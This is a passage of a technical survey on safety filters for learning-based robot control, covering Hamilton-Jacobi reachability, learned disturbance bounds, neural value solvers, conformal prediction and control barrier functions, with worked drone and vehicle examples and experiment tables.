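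If the true disturbance is 3 m/s², the drone needs one metre to stop, so the filter acts too late and the drone hits the floor at about 1.3 m/s. Assuming a larger disturbance would prevent this, but it would also keep the policy out of more of the room. If the assumed disturbance is above 5 m/s², no state is safe, because full thrust cannot counter the worst case.

### The game

To find the safe states in general, let $l(x)$ measure how far a state $x$ is from violating a limit, with negative values for violations. For the drone, $l$ is the height above the floor. The controller tries to keep $l$ high and the disturbance tries to push it down. The value of a state is the lowest $l$ that the system will ever reach from there if both play perfectly:

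$$V(x)=\inf_{d}\;\sup_{u}\;\inf_{t\ge 0}\; l(x(t)).$$

The safe set consists of all states with $V(x)\ge 0$. For the falling drone with height $z$, downward speed $s$ and a worst-case disturbance of 1.5 m/s², the value is $V = z - s^2/7$. At a height of 80 centimetres and a downward speed of 2 metres per second, $V$ is 0.23 metres, so the drone will stop at least 23 centimetres above the floor if it brakes at once.

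The disturbance has an advantage in this game because it can respond to the controller's command at the same instant. Bansal and colleagues explain that this is because a guarantee has to cover the worst possible gust for whatever command the controller picks, not because the wind reacts to the drone.

For most systems, the value has no simple formula, so a program computes it backwards in time from $V(x,T)=l(x)$ by solving the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation:

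$$\min\left\{\,l(x)-V,\;\; \frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\max_{u}\min_{d}\;\nabla V\cdot f(x,u,d)\right\}=0.$$

Here $f$ gives the rate of change of the state. At every point, either the system is as close to its limit now as it will ever be, so $V=l$, or optimal play by both sides keeps $V$ constant. The program stores the values of $V$ on a grid of states and updates them until they stop changing, at which point they hold for all future time.

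### Taking over at the edge

When $V(x)>0$, the filter applies the policy's command unchanged. Otherwise it applies the safe command, which raises $V$ fastest under the worst disturbance. The state changes continuously, so it can leave the safe set only by crossing the edge, and the command inside the set does not affect safety. The filter therefore works with any policy, as the predictive filter does.

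This continuity argument assumes that the filter monitors the state continuously. A filter that runs at fixed intervals, like the wheeled loader's, has to switch a little before the state reaches the edge of the safe set.

At the edge of the safe set, any command that stops $V$ from falling would be enough, and a filter could pick the one closest to the policy's proposal. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) preferred the command predicted to raise $V$ fastest, because the model might be wrong and a faster predicted rise leaves more room for error.

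### Learning the size of the disturbance

The first version of this scheme for learning systems used a fixed worst case. *Guaranteeing safe online machine learning via reachability analysis* (Gillula, 2013) describes a quadrotor that used it to keep a ground vehicle in its camera's view while learning how the vehicle moved. The vehicle's motion was unknown but bounded.

A fixed bound on the disturbance has to cover the worst conditions anywhere, even if they occur only in one corner of the room. Gillula and Tomlin (2012), in *Reducing Conservativeness in Safety Guarantees by Learning Disturbances Online*, therefore let the bound vary from state to state, estimated it from flight data and periodically recomputed the safe set. They used reinforcement learning on a real quadrotor to learn an altitude controller, which outperformed the one they had tuned by hand.

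This left open how to treat outliers, sensor noise and states that the drone had not yet visited. Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues (2014), in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, addressed these problems by fitting a Gaussian process to the difference between measured and predicted acceleration. At each state, the process gives a mean $\bar d(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, and the assumed disturbance is anything in

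$$\hat D(x)=[\,\bar d(x)-2\sigma(x),\;\bar d(x)+2\sigma(x)\,].$$

As in the predictive controller of Koller and colleagues, the uncertainty shrinks where data accumulate, so the safe set can grow during operation.

The learned interval can also be wrong, and then the computed safe set may contain states from which the drone will crash. Akametalu and colleagues showed that the safe commands can still keep the system inside any contour of $V$ at or above zero, provided the true disturbance is within the assumed interval along that contour, even if the interval is wrong elsewhere. In the falling-drone example, suppose that air effects near the floor exceed the assumed 1.5 m/s², but only below 30 centimetres. The contour $V=0.3$ lies entirely above that height, so a filter that takes over there still works, as if the floor were 30 centimetres higher.

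Because the correct contours are unknown, Akametalu and colleagues compute a reliability margin from each measured disturbance to detect when the model may be wrong. The margin is 1 in the middle of the interval, 0 at its ends and negative outside. When it falls to 0.1 or below, meaning the measurement is at least 1.8 standard deviations from the mean, the filter shrinks the permitted region to the contour through the current state. The region stays that size or shrinks further until a new model is ready.

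In a test on a real quadrotor, the first model assumed a disturbance ten times smaller than the conservative bound used in another flight. Without the check, the drone hit the ground twice in a row. With it, the drone retreated to the state with the highest computed value and waited there for a better model. The first measurements were already outside the assumed interval, so no theorem guaranteed safety, and the retreat was only the best available response.

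### Two tests of confidence

Fisac and colleagues replaced the reliability margin with probabilities. Their global test asks how likely it is, given all the data so far, that at least one usable contour is correct along its whole length:

$$\gamma(x)=\Pr\big(\exists\,\alpha\in[0,V(x)]:\; d(y)\in\hat D(y)\ \text{for all } y \text{ with } V(y)=\alpha\big).$$

If $\gamma$ falls to a chosen threshold, the filter takes over. With probability at least equal to that threshold, a correct contour still exists and the drone stays safe forever.

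The local test considers only the current state:

$$\lambda(x)=\Pr\big(d(x)\in\hat D(x)\big).$$

Suppose the filter's disturbance model has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², which gives a 95% interval of about ±1 m/s². If new measurements move the estimated mean to 0.8 m/s² but don't change the standard deviation, the probability that the disturbance is inside the original interval falls to about 64%. If this probability is below a chosen threshold, the filter applies the safe command. That command keeps $V$ from falling at that moment with probability at least $\lambda$, but it doesn't guarantee that the drone will be safe a second later.

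Only the local test ran in real time, because it needs just a short formula at one point. The global test has to approximate each contour, which contains infinitely many points, with a sample and calculate the probability that the interval is correct at all the sampled points together. The numerical methods available to Fisac and colleagues could do this efficiently for about 25 points in total. The team derived a lower bound on this probability that took less computation and allowed about 25 points per contour, but it was still too slow for many robots with onboard computers.

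High confidence at every point does not guarantee high confidence along a whole contour. If the interval is correct with probability 95% at each of 25 points, and the errors are independent, it is correct at all of them with probability 28%. Errors at neighbouring states are usually related, which raises this probability but does not guarantee that it is high.

### The quadrotor experiments

Fisac and colleagues tested the framework on two quadrotors that learned to follow a changing target height. A motion-capture system measured their position, and a conventional controller kept them level, so the safety calculation needed only height and vertical speed. The policy was a set of feedback gains, far simpler than a deep network. The switching law works the same way for either kind of policy, but the experiments provide no evidence about how deep policies learn under it.

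In the first experiment, every weight in the policy started at zero. The target alternated between 1.5 metres and 10 centimetres above the floor, and the filter assumed a disturbance of up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction everywhere. The drone began in mid-air and immediately went into free fall. At the edge of the safe set, the filter commanded full thrust and stopped the fall just above the ground. The drone hovered there for a while as control alternated between the policy and the filter. After about 40 seconds, the drone climbed towards its target under the policy's control, and after 60 seconds it was roughly following the target. By then the filter intervened only during steep descents, and the drone never crashed.

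The second experiment started with hand-tuned weights and let the drone update its model. After 10 seconds of flight, the drone fitted a Gaussian process and recomputed the safe set, which took about two seconds. The new set was too large because it was based on so little data. The drone soon measured disturbances close to the ends of the assumed interval, and the local test repeatedly kept it from following the target towards the ground. A third safe set, based on 20 seconds of data, was smaller than the second but larger than the cautious first set. The drone went back to following its target, and the local test did not intervene again.

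In the third experiment, a lighter drone flew with an assumed disturbance of up to 2 m/s². About 45 seconds into the flight, the researchers switched on a fan on the floor that blew sideways and slightly upwards. To stay level, the drone used thrust it needed for climbing, and this effect was stronger near the ground. Without the local test, the drone struck the floor repeatedly, but with it, the drone detected the mismatch and stayed out of the disturbed region for the rest of the flight.

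This is direct evidence that a check during flight can save a drone whose model has become wrong, although Fisac and colleagues show only one flight with the check and one without. The fan was also a favourable case because its effect increased gradually as the drone descended, so the filter could detect it early. If a 3 m/s² disturbance began abruptly 50 centimetres above the floor, a drone falling at 2 metres per second would detect it too late to stop.

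### How interventions slow learning

In the early seconds of the first experiment, the filter controlled the drone most of the time. The learning algorithm improves a policy using the results of that policy's own commands, so data recorded while the filter was in control were almost useless for learning. The policy also had no information about where the safe set ended and kept steering towards the edge.

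Akametalu and colleagues had already proposed a remedy, which is to add a penalty to the learning cost:

$$C_S(x,u)=C(x,u)-\kappa\,\log\big(V(x)-V_L\big),$$

where $V_L$ is the value at which the filter takes over and $\kappa$ is a small weight. The penalty is mild well inside the safe set and rises without limit at the edge. They tested it in simulation on a cart that had to swing up a pole without leaving a one-metre track. With the penalty, the policy learned the task faster and the filter intervened less often. The weight has to be small, or the policy will avoid useful states near the edge that are in fact safe.

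### Errors that depend on the command

The Berkeley experiments assumed that the disturbance depends on the state but not on the command. A weak rotor breaks this assumption, because it produces a bigger shortfall at full thrust than at idle. Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024), in *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, allow for both kinds of error:

$$\dot x = \bar f_1(x)+d_1+\big(\bar f_2(x)+d_2\big)\,u.$$

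The error $d_2$ multiplies the command $u$, so the controller can sometimes reduce the uncertainty by using a smaller command. The model comes from an ensemble of five neural networks, and the assumed error bounds are plus or minus three standard deviations of their predictions. The game still has an exact solution at each state if each error and command has its own range that includes zero.

On a simulated pendulum, with 300 training samples, this method produced a safe set that lay entirely inside the true one. Using the networks' average prediction without an error bound produced a set that included unsafe states. A third version used one error bound for all states, calibrated to cover 95% of cases. That bound was so wide that the computed safe set was empty.

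Wang and colleagues then drove a small wheeled robot carrying a payload inside a rectangular area. The robot left the area when it started from two points that the average model classed as safe, even under that model's safe commands. It stayed inside when it started from two nearby points in the safe set that allowed for model error. A filter based on the textbook equations for such a vehicle also let the robot leave. These are very few runs, and disagreement among networks is only a rough guide to their error, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

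### The cost of a grid

The robot in that experiment had four state variables, and the Berkeley drones had two or three. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* describes grids as practical only for fewer than six variables. With 81 grid points per variable, a grid over three variables has about 530,000 points, and a grid over six has about 280 billion. A grid over the 12 variables of a drone's full motion would be far too large for any computer.

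Some systems split into parts that do not affect one another, so a program can solve a small game for each part. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) uses this approach and saves further time by starting each update from the previous safe set and by beginning on a coarse grid that it refines later. It applies the method to a ten-variable model of a quadcopter near hover in unknown wind. The results are exact or conservative, but many machines cannot be split this way, especially in fast manoeuvres where the motions interact.

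### Neural solvers

A neural network can represent $V$ without a grid. DeepReach, published in 2021, trains one by sampling states at random and penalising any violation of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. The trained network never satisfies the equation exactly, and the penalty treats errors in both directions alike. A value that is too low makes the filter intervene unnecessarily, but one that is too high can make an unsafe state count as safe.

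*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) trains the network to underestimate the value. Its output is the limit function $l$ minus a positive correction, so it can never exceed $l$. The method also replaces zero in the equation with a safety margin $\epsilon$ and penalises errors towards the unsafe side more heavily. An exact solution of the modified equation would be between 0 and $\epsilon\tau$ below the true value, where $\tau$ is the time horizon. The margin also covers model mismatch that alters the value's rate of change by no more than $\epsilon$. Both results require the network to satisfy its condition everywhere, which training cannot ensure.

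They used the networks as safety filters in simulation and recorded how often the vehicles collided.

| Task | State variables | Opponent | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two aircraft, relative positions | 3 | Simple pursuit | 17.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Two aircraft, relative positions | 3 | Learned | 21.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Two aircraft, absolute positions | 6 | Simple pursuit | 14.0% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
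| Two aircraft, absolute positions | 6 | Learned | 16.0% | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Three vehicles | 9 | None | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| Quadrotor and obstacle | 13 | None | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

ConDR had the fewest collisions in every row, and it intervened hardly more often than DeepReach except on the quadrotor. However, all the aircraft runs began in states that an accurate grid solution had classed as safe, so a perfect filter would have prevented every collision. The three-variable and six-variable tasks describe the same encounter in different coordinates, yet ConDR's collision rate against the learned opponent was 0.4% in one and 7.8% in the other. No exact solution exists for the nine-variable and 13-variable tasks, so some of those runs may have started in states from which a collision was unavoidable.

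When Givens and colleagues changed the aircraft's speeds without updating the filter, the collision rate stayed level until the relative change reached about $\epsilon$, then rose. A larger margin tolerated more mismatch but made the safe set less accurate.

*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) extends neural solvers to benchmark problems with up to 80 state variables. Earlier solvers needed accurate gradients of the value function, which are hard to learn in high dimensions. The new solver works in discrete time steps and trains backwards from the final moment in short windows, each of which provides the starting values for the next. It also handled a simulated racing task with inputs of more than 16,000 dimensions. This removes much of the limit on size, but learning an accurate value function does not prove that it never overstates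 safety.

### What statistics can restore

Designers can measure a network's errors even if they cannot prove it correct. Givens and colleagues sampled 200,000 combinations of state and time and calculated a bound on the violation of the equation that holds, with 99.9% confidence, over 99% of the sampled region. Raising the filter's switching level to match this bound enlarges the unsafe set. For the 13-variable quadrotor, the enlarged set took up 7.1% of the region, compared with 12.4% for DeepReach. Proving that this set contains every unsafe state would require the bound to hold everywhere. The remaining 1% of the region is about a seventh the size of the enlarged set, so it could contain many of the states that matter most.

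In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) run the learned safe policy from 10,000 sampled states and record how far the network overestimated the value that the policy achieved. The filter subtracts a high quantile of these overestimates from every later prediction. This technique, conformal prediction, works for any network, but it assumes that new states resemble the sampled ones. The correction can break that assumption because it makes the filter more cautious, so the filter takes over earlier, in states where the safe policy has little training.

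The effect appeared in their simulated overtaking task with ten state variables. The unfiltered controller crashed or left the road in 46% of 50 runs. Five filters, trained identically except for their random starting weights, reduced this to between 2% and 22%, and the worst had received the largest correction. An ensemble that always followed the member with the highest corrected value failed in 4% of runs. It did not beat the best member, but with an ensemble the designer does not need to know in advance which member is best.

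A second stage avoids the problem of shifted states by testing the finished system. If $k$ of $N$ complete runs from randomly drawn starts violate a limit, the probability that a new run is safe follows a $\mathrm{Beta}(N-k,\,k+1)$ distribution. With 2 violations in 50 runs, the failure rate is below about 12% with 95% confidence. This bound applies to whole runs rather than single time steps. If the runs are simulated, it holds only for the simulator and does not account for model mismatch.

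In *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction*, Kim and colleagues (2026) widen the Gaussian process's error region until, with a chosen probability, it contains the true dynamics at every state and command at once, rather than at each point separately. To find the width, they draw 1,000 complete functions from the process, record the largest deviation of each from the mean, and take a high quantile of those deviations. Their two-variable example covers 15,129 combinations of state and command, whereas the global test of Fisac and colleagues was limited to roughly 25 points. The calculation happens before operation, so it doesn't have to run in real time.

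A second formula also covers the continuous range between the grid points, but its region is wider. The table gives the width in standard deviations and the share of the true safe set that each method recovered from 100 observations.

| Required probability | Width, grid only | Safe set recovered | Width, continuous range | Safe set recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 4.73 | 74.6% | 6.45 | 63.0% |
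| 99% | 5.32 | 70.9% | 7.33 | 54.5% |
| 99.9% | 5.63 | 68.3% | 8.02 | 48.7% |

A width of about 2.1 would be enough for 90% confidence at a single point. Covering the whole grid more than doubles that width, but most of the safe set remains. An earlier method that limits how quickly the dynamics can change recovered 51.3%, even though its limit was computed from the true system.

The reliability of the probability depends on the Gaussian process. In a second simulated example, changing the assumed smoothness of the dynamics lowered the recovered share from 92.4% to 57.0%. All the computed sets were still safe, but the theorem does not guarantee this when the smoothness assumption is wrong. The theorem also requires noise-free data and dynamics that do not change after the data are collected. A fan that starts after data collection changes the dynamics, and a filter can detect this only by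 comparing predictions with measurements during flight.

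## Barrier functions and learned error bounds around deep policies

A reachability filter depends on a value function over the whole state space, which requires either a grid too large for most machines or a neural network that may overstate safety. A control barrier function needs less computation because the designer supplies or learns a formula for the safe set, and the filter checks one inequality at the current state. Model error enters as a single term, so an engineer can add a learned error bound to the inequality.

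### The barrier condition

Suppose the system obeys $\dot x = f(x)+g(x)u$, so that its rate of change depends linearly on the command $u$. Let $h(x)$ be zero or more in the permitted states and negative elsewhere. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, call $h$ a control barrier function if in every state at least one available command satisfies

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)\;\ge\;-\alpha\,h(x).$$

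The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant (the general definition allows any increasing function of $h$ that is zero when $h=0$). The condition lets $h$ fall quickly when it is large but only slowly when it is small. At the edge, where $h=0$, $h$ cannot fall, so a system that starts in the permitted set stays there. The condition also excludes very little, because if some controller can keep the system inside a bounded set with a smooth edge, then $h$ satisfies the condition on that set for some choice of the increasing function.

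The filter takes the policy's command $u_\pi$ and finds the closest command that meets the condition. This is a quadratic program, a small optimisation that computers solve quickly. With a single barrier and no actuator limits, it reduces to a formula:

$$u = u_\pi + \frac{\max\{0,-\Omega\}}{\|a\|^2}\,a,\qquad a=g(x)^\top\nabla h(x),\qquad \Omega=a^\top u_\pi+\nabla h(x)\cdot f(x)+\alpha h(x).$$

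$\Omega$ is the amount by which the policy's command satisfies the condition. If $\Omega$ is zero or more, the command passes unchanged. Otherwise, the filter adds the smallest correction that brings $\Omega$ up to zero.

### A vehicle approaching a wall

Suppose a policy sets the speed $u$ at which a small vehicle drives towards a wall, and the vehicle must stay at least half a metre away. Let $d$ be the distance to the wall in metres, $h=d-0.5$, and $\alpha=1$ per second. If the model is perfect, $\dot h=-u$ and the condition becomes $u\le h$. At 3 metres from the wall, the filter leaves a command of 1 metre per second unchanged and reduces a command of 4 metres per second to 2.5. The maximum allowed speed falls as the vehicle gets closer, so the vehicle must slow down as it nears the half-metre limit and does not cross it.

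Now suppose the real speed is $u+e$, where the error $e$ comes from a slope or worn tyres and is at most 0.2 metres per second either way. The condition has to hold for the worst error, so the cap becomes $u\le h-0.2$. If the error is zero, the bound makes the vehicle stop 20 centimetres short of the limit.

If the error is really 0.5, the vehicle settles 30 centimetres past the limit and 20 centimetres from the wall, with the filter commanding half a metre per second in reverse. In general, the overshoot is the amount by which the error exceeds its bound, divided by $\alpha$. An error of 0.8 would drive the vehicle into the wall. Ames and colleagues point out that the failure is gradual because the same condition forces $h$ back up towards zero outside the permitted set. This works only if the actuators can deliver the correction. A vehicle with no reverse gear can at best command zero speed,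 so any lasting error towards the wall, even one below 0.2, would eventually carry it into the wall.

Raising $\alpha$ to 4 cuts the overshoot from 30 centimetres to 7.5 centimetres, but the vehicle then brakes later and, from a given speed, four times as hard.

### Where the bound comes from

The Gaussian-process bound $\beta\sigma(x,u)$, also used in the predictive filters, requires the unknown part of the dynamics to be smooth, and the engineer has to supply a limit on its complexity. It also assumes full state measurements and noise with thin tails. Under these assumptions, the bound holds with a stated probability for every state throughout learning, even if the algorithm chooses its own data. Changing the policy therefore does not by itself invalidate the bound, but a new policy can violate the smoothness assumption by taking the system somewhere the dynamics are less smooth, for example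 by driving fast enough for the tyres to skid.

Ensembles of neural networks handle more data and more state variables, but their error bound is an empirical guess. It depends on the data covering the states in which the system will operate, or at least on the networks disagreeing wherever they are wrong. As the policy improves, it visits new states, where both conditions can fail.

*CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) sets its safety margin by averaging the noise levels that its networks predict. It leaves out the disagreement between their mean predictions, so the margin need not widen where data are missing. The formula also subtracts the margin from the predicted state rather than from $h$, which is cautious only if $h$ rises with every state variable. For a speed limit written as $h=v_{\max}-v$, this subtraction would loosen the limit.

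Conformal prediction sets the error bound from past residuals, the differences between predicted and measured values. With $K$ residuals and an acceptable miss rate $p$, the threshold is the residual of rank $\lceil (K+1)(1-p)\rceil$, counting from the smallest. For a miss rate of 2%, this is the second largest of 100 residuals, and with fewer than 49 residuals there is no finite threshold. The method does not assume smoothness, but it requires exchangeability, meaning that the next residual is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. This condition fails if the past residuals come from a vehicle that never exceeded 1 metre per second and the policy, as it learns, starts driving at 4, which it may do.

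Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, respond by adjusting the miss rate after every step:

$$p_{t+1}=p_t+\eta\,(p-m_t),$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the latest residual exceeded the threshold and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is a step size. Each miss lowers $p_t$ and so raises the next threshold. Adding up this equation over $T$ steps shows that the observed miss rate differs from $p$ by $(p_{T+1}-p_1)/(\eta T)$, which goes to zero as long as $p_t$ stays bounded. The long-run average is therefore right even without exchangeability. However, the theorem that Zhou and colleagues state gives a probability for each step, and the update rule does not support that. Misses can still cluster when the vehicle first reaches a new speed. Keeping $p_t$ bounded also requires an infinite threshold whenever it falls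 below zero, and no command could satisfy that.

### Growing a region of proven stability

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, used a learned error bound to prove that a system returns to its target. The proof uses a Lyapunov function $v$, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If every step lowers $v$ throughout the region $v\le c$, a system that starts there stays there and converges to the target. This condition is stronger than a barrier function's, because the state must also remain in every smaller region of this form once it enters.

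When the model is uncertain, the highest value $v$ could take after the step must be below its current value. Suppose a policy is predicted to shrink a deviation $x$ to $0.8x$ in one step, with an error of at most $0.05x^2$. The deviation provably shrinks if $0.8|x|+0.05x^2<|x|$, which means $|x|<4$. If new data halve the error bound, the proven region grows to $|x|<8$.

The algorithm starts from a policy that stabilises the system in some small region. It finds the largest region where it can prove stability, then takes a measurement at the most uncertain point from which the next state provably stays inside. It uses the measurement to update the Gaussian process, adjusts the policy, and repeats. Berkenkamp and colleagues proved that, with a chosen probability, the estimated region always lies inside the true one. An idealised version also explores as far as an algorithm could if it already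 knew the dynamics inside the safe region to a set accuracy. The practical version lacks this second guarantee.

A computer cannot check infinitely many states, so the method checks a grid of them and requires $v$ to fall by an extra amount at each grid point, enough to ensure that $v$ also falls between the points. The extra amount is proportional to the grid spacing and grows with the steepness of the policy network. Like the reachability grids, this grid limits the method to systems with few state variables.

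The experiment used a simulated pendulum that had to balance upright with limited torque. The initial model underestimated the mass and ignored friction. The policy was a network with two hidden layers of 32 units. The pendulum never fell, and after 50 data points the policy had a much larger proven region and performed much better. Like Koller and colleagues after them, the team fixed $\beta$ at 2 instead of using the theoretical value, so the stated probability applies to each state separately, not to the whole region.

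### Neural certificates and formal verification

A neural network can also represent the barrier or Lyapunov function itself. Training pushes the network to satisfy the barrier or Lyapunov condition at sampled states, but the states in between remain unchecked. The aim of formal verification is to prove that the condition holds at every state in a region.

One way to verify a neural barrier function is to use an SMT solver, a program that searches for a counterexample or proves that none exists, but this becomes very slow for larger networks. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) replaces the search with linear bounds. For example, if the input $z$ to a unit that outputs $\max(0,z)$ lies between −1 and 2, the output lies between the lines $0$ and $\tfrac{2}{3}(z+1)$. The verifier carries such bounds through every layer, adds similar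 bounds for the dynamics, and checks whether the lowest value these bounds allow meets the barrier condition. The method outperformed SMT-based tools on a range of benchmarks and handled significantly larger networks.

The number of state variables in the controlled system, more than the size of the network, is still the main obstacle to provably safe methods. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) report in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* that earlier methods struggle or become impractical on systems with up to ten state variables. Their method reaches ten by certifying only a small region around an equilibrium, where a simple linear controller keeps the system. A learned backup policy tries to steer the system into that region from elsewhere. At each decision, the filter simulates the backup policy from the current state, and if the simulated path reaches the certified region without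 a violation, the state is safe. The backup network needs no certificate of its own, because a poor backup policy only makes the safe set smaller.

In simulation, they applied it to lane keeping and to a ten-variable quadrotor flying a vertical loop. The policies were safe in every run and outperformed all the baselines. But the proof assumes the dynamics are known and free of random disturbances. The same limitation applies to any certificate verified against a nominal model. Covering model mismatch would require proving the inequality with an error bound subtracted, and that bound would again come from one of the three sources above.

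### Violations and lost reward when the dynamics are unknown

Zhou and colleagues measured what the error bound contributes. They gave a learning algorithm wrong physical parameters, such as a cart mass of 1.5 kilograms instead of 1.0, and counted how many of 100 simulated experiments stayed within the limits throughout training.

| System | No barrier | Barrier without error bound | Barrier with conformal bound |
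| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart and pole | 0% | 19% | 100% |
| Quadrotor in wind | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The barrier without an error bound scored only 19%, but its violations on the cart were small on average. Its average worst value of $h$ was −0.013, which for a stationary cart means 1.6 centimetres past a limit of 2.5 metres. With no barrier, the average was −1.69, or 1.6 metres past the limit. The conformal bound therefore mostly removed small violations, as expected from the wall example. The chosen 2% miss rate applies to single steps, while the table counts whole experiments, so the 98% does not confirm that rate.

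Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) assume less prior knowledge in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their system, PECTS, learns both the dynamics and the barrier, and plans with an ensemble. They trained five policies per task and tested each in 200 simulated episodes. The table compares PECTS with the highest-scoring of four other methods, regardless of safety. Scores are rewards for the circle tasks and success rates for the goal tasks.

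| Task | PECTS score | PECTS safe episodes | Best other score | Its safe episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wheeled robot, circle | 1,195 | 100% | 1,275 | 100% |
| Car-like robot, circle | 1,154 | 100% | 1,267 | 85.3% |
| Point mass, circle | 1,107 | 100% | 1,270 | 100% |
| Wheeled robot, goal | 99.9% | 100% | 90.8% | 100% |
| Car-like robot, goal | 98.0% | 100% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Point mass, goal | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.4% |

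PECTS lost between 6% and 13% of the reward on the circle tasks and none on the goal tasks. In two of the three circle tasks, a competing method got more reward and was just as safe, so part of that loss brought no extra safety in these tests.

The theory behind PECTS is much weaker than these results. Kaypak and colleagues prove that the real system meets the barrier condition if the planned command satisfies it by a margin at least as large as the model's error, but they have no independent bound on that error. They also bound the probability of leaving the safe set within a given number of steps. An earlier theorem gave values close to 1 throughout a test episode, which guarantees nothing. Their new bound is close to zero for 25 steps, or half a second, but for 40 or 50 steps it rises when the robot is near an obstacle. By comparison, an episode of the circle task lasts 1,000 steps.

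Two other methods controlled simulated walking and running robots. For one of them, CAPSULE, Narava and colleagues trained their ensemble on a million recorded transitions before any online learning, then limited the speed of three robots, Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah. CAPSULE violated the limits less often than the alternatives and earned comparable rewards, though the alternative with the most violations on Hopper and Walker earned more. The recorded data set is as large as the whole online training run, and a real machine would have to collect it safely.

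In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) address the data-coverage problem. For a fixed state, a barrier condition permits only the commands on one side of a flat boundary. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, uses reinforcement learning to find that boundary without a barrier function. It trains inside the learned model and penalises both failures and states in which the ensemble is uncertain. As data accumulate, the uncertain region shrinks and the filter permits more commands.

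Dyna-SAuR had at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than the alternatives on both a cart-and-pole task and Walker, which has 17 state variables. No training run on the cart-and-pole task had more than one failure. An unfiltered method that used the same kind of model earned more reward on both tasks, and on Walker the filtered policy stopped improving because the region of confident predictions grew too slowly. Eisele and colleagues state that safety carries over to the real system only where the model is accurate.

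### Commands the actuators cannot deliver

The filter can enforce the barrier condition only if some available command satisfies it. Suppose the vehicle's policy now sets acceleration instead of speed, and the brakes can decelerate the vehicle by at most 5 m/s². The distance $D$ to the limit changes at a rate $-v$, which does not contain the acceleration, so with $h=D$ the filter cannot satisfy the condition by changing the command. Designers therefore use $h=D-\tau v$, a barrier from adaptive cruise control that requires a fixed minimum time gap $\tau$.

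With $\tau=1$ second, a vehicle at the edge of this set must decelerate at $v/\tau$. At 8 metres per second and 8 metres from the limit, the condition requires 8 m/s², so the optimisation has no solution, although full braking would stop the vehicle in 6.4 metres. At 12 metres per second and 12 metres from the limit, the barrier classes the state as safe, but stopping takes 14.4 metres.

One remedy is to build the barrier from a manoeuvre the machine can perform. Ames and colleagues define $h$ as the smallest margin the system would reach if it began an evasive manoeuvre now. For full braking this gives $h=D-v^2/2a$, where $a$ is the maximum deceleration. The manoeuvre itself always satisfies the condition, so the filter always has at least one option. Yun and colleagues use the same principle with a learned manoeuvre. But if the real brakes are weaker than modelled, that option may not exist.

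The US Air Force Test Pilot School has flown a barrier filter on a modified F-16. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 test scenarios over five flights, with limits on altitude, g-forces and position. The filter blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, giving the manoeuvre more weight as the aircraft approaches a limit. It kept the aircraft within the limits in every test, even when the pilot tried to break them. This is strong evidence that barrier filters can work on a fast, complicated machine, but weaker evidence that they can work with deep policies, because a human was flying and the filter used a conventional model of the aircraft.

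Another remedy is to let the filter violate the barrier condition with a penalty. CAPSULE does this, and so does *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026), which treats actuator limits as hard and learned barrier conditions as flexible, so its optimisation has a solution in every state. In an agile racing task with unknown dynamics, the filter eliminated all unsafe episodes without lowering the success rate, and it ran more than 100 times a second on one processor core. But the solution is not always safe, since finding one may require violating the barrier condition. PECTS instead ignores the task after five failed searches and looks for the commands that best restore the safety margin. It used this fallback early in training but not in the final tests.

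### Sampling and delay

The proof assumes that the filter acts continuously. In the first wall example, a filter that holds each command for $\Delta t$ seconds multiplies $h$ by $1-\alpha\Delta t$ at each step when the policy drives as fast as allowed. The vehicle stays within its limit if $\alpha\Delta t\le 1$, which any reasonable computer is fast enough to meet. Delay is more restrictive because, if the filter uses measurements that are $\theta$ seconds old, a vehicle starting from rest can cross the limit once $\alpha\theta$ exceeds $1/e$, or about 0.37. With $\alpha=4$, this happens when the delay exceeds 92 milliseconds. The high $\alpha$ that reduced the overshoot from model error therefore also reduces the delay the filter can tolerate.

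Researchers have adapted the barrier condition to input delays and sampled control. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023), a review of practical difficulties, cites work from 2020 on delays and from 2022 on sampling. Many learning methods use a discrete-time version, $h(x_{t+1})\ge(1-\gamma)h(x_t)$ with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which accounts for holding the command between samples but checks safety only at the sampling times. These adaptations do not help if the delay is longer than the designer assumed.

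### Who writes the barrier

A formula for $h$ is easy to write for a wall but may not be for a walking robot, and a wrong formula can classify states as safe when failure from them is unavoidable. When the equations of motion are polynomials, a program can search for a polynomial barrier and prove it valid at the same time, but the search has to alternate between parts of the problem.

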